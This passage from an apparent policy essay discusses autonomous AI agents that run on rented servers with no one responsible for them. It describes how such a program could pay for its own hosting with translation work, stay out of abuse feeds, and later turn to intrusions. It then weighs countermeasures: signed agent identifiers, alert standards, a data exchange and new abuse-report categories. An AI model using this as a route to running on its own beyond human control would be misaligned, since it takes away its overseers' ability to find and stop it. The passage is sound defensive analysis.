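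The best counterargument is that a program doesn't have to grow. The blog *Root Cause* argues that an AI agent could earn money from work that harms nobody, though probably not enough to train new models. Suppose a server that can run a capable model costs $2,000 a month and the program earns $3,000 a month from translation. It can then run for years on that one server. A thousand copies would need $2 million a month and many more customers and accounts. Banks and tax authorities might become suspicious at that scale, but abuse feeds don't collect their suspicions.

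The known cases can't settle the argument, because they all come from decoys, victims or developers' records, where a quiet program wouldn't appear. Rapid growth would probably force most programs into some visible abuse. A small program with modest costs could plausibly avoid it, and may do little harm while that lasts. A program that behaves well for a year and then starts breaking into machines is the difficult case, because abuse feeds would list it only after the change, when it might already have money and several servers.

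### Identifiers, alerts and a new kind of report

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that AI agents carry identifiers. An agent would present a cryptographically signed token to each service it contacts. The token would identify the agent, the organisation responsible for it, the model it uses and what it is allowed to do. In their example, a hospital registers an agent that submits insurance claims. An insurer could check the token against a registry, and would know which organisation to contact if the agent began asking for unrelated records.

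Identifiers would mostly help investigators rule out legitimate agents. If 9,000 of the 10,000 legitimate agents in the earlier example carried valid ones, investigators would have 1,010 servers to examine instead of 10,010. Only 10 of those would be targets, and the rest might belong to small firms that hadn't registered. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that agents running on attackers' own models would mostly have no identifier, and that the scheme won't be useful until it is widely adopted. They suggest starting with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, which can require identifiers from anyone who connects.

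A hosting company would gain less than the insurer. The agent shows its token to the services it contacts, normally over an encrypted connection, so the hosting company doesn't see the token.

The same report proposes a standard for public alerts about AI attackers. AI developers would have to describe the model version, the degree of automation and the attack methods, and publish promptly in a machine-readable format. IP addresses, domains and file hashes would have low priority because a capable agent can change them easily. That makes sense for a company defending its own network, but IP addresses should have high priority for a hosting company, which needs them to find the customer. Developers could send the address straight to the host and publish the rest later.

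An accompanying proposal, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, would have AI developers and cloud companies share such data, on the model of the Global Signal Exchange. It would include at least the cloud companies, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement leaves out. But the exchange would deal with offensive agents, so it wouldn't cover the quiet program either.

A new category of abuse report could be modest or ambitious. The modest version is a label, "suspected AI agent", that reporters add to ordinary complaints about intrusions or fraud. Hosts would handle these complaints as they do now, but researchers could count the labels instead of depending on a few decoys. Many of the labels would be guesses, so reporters should have to state their evidence.

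A more ambitious option is a separate report category for software that nobody is responsible for. It would work only if hosts first changed their terms to require that every server have a named person or company who can stop what runs on it. A reporter could then claim that a server has no such person or company, and the host could check by asking the customer for proof of identity. The host would have to allow time for a reply, or a legitimate customer who is on holiday might lose their website. Bulletproof hosts would ignore the rule. The rule also wouldn't cover a program whose owner is easy to identify and reach but stopped paying attention to it months ago.
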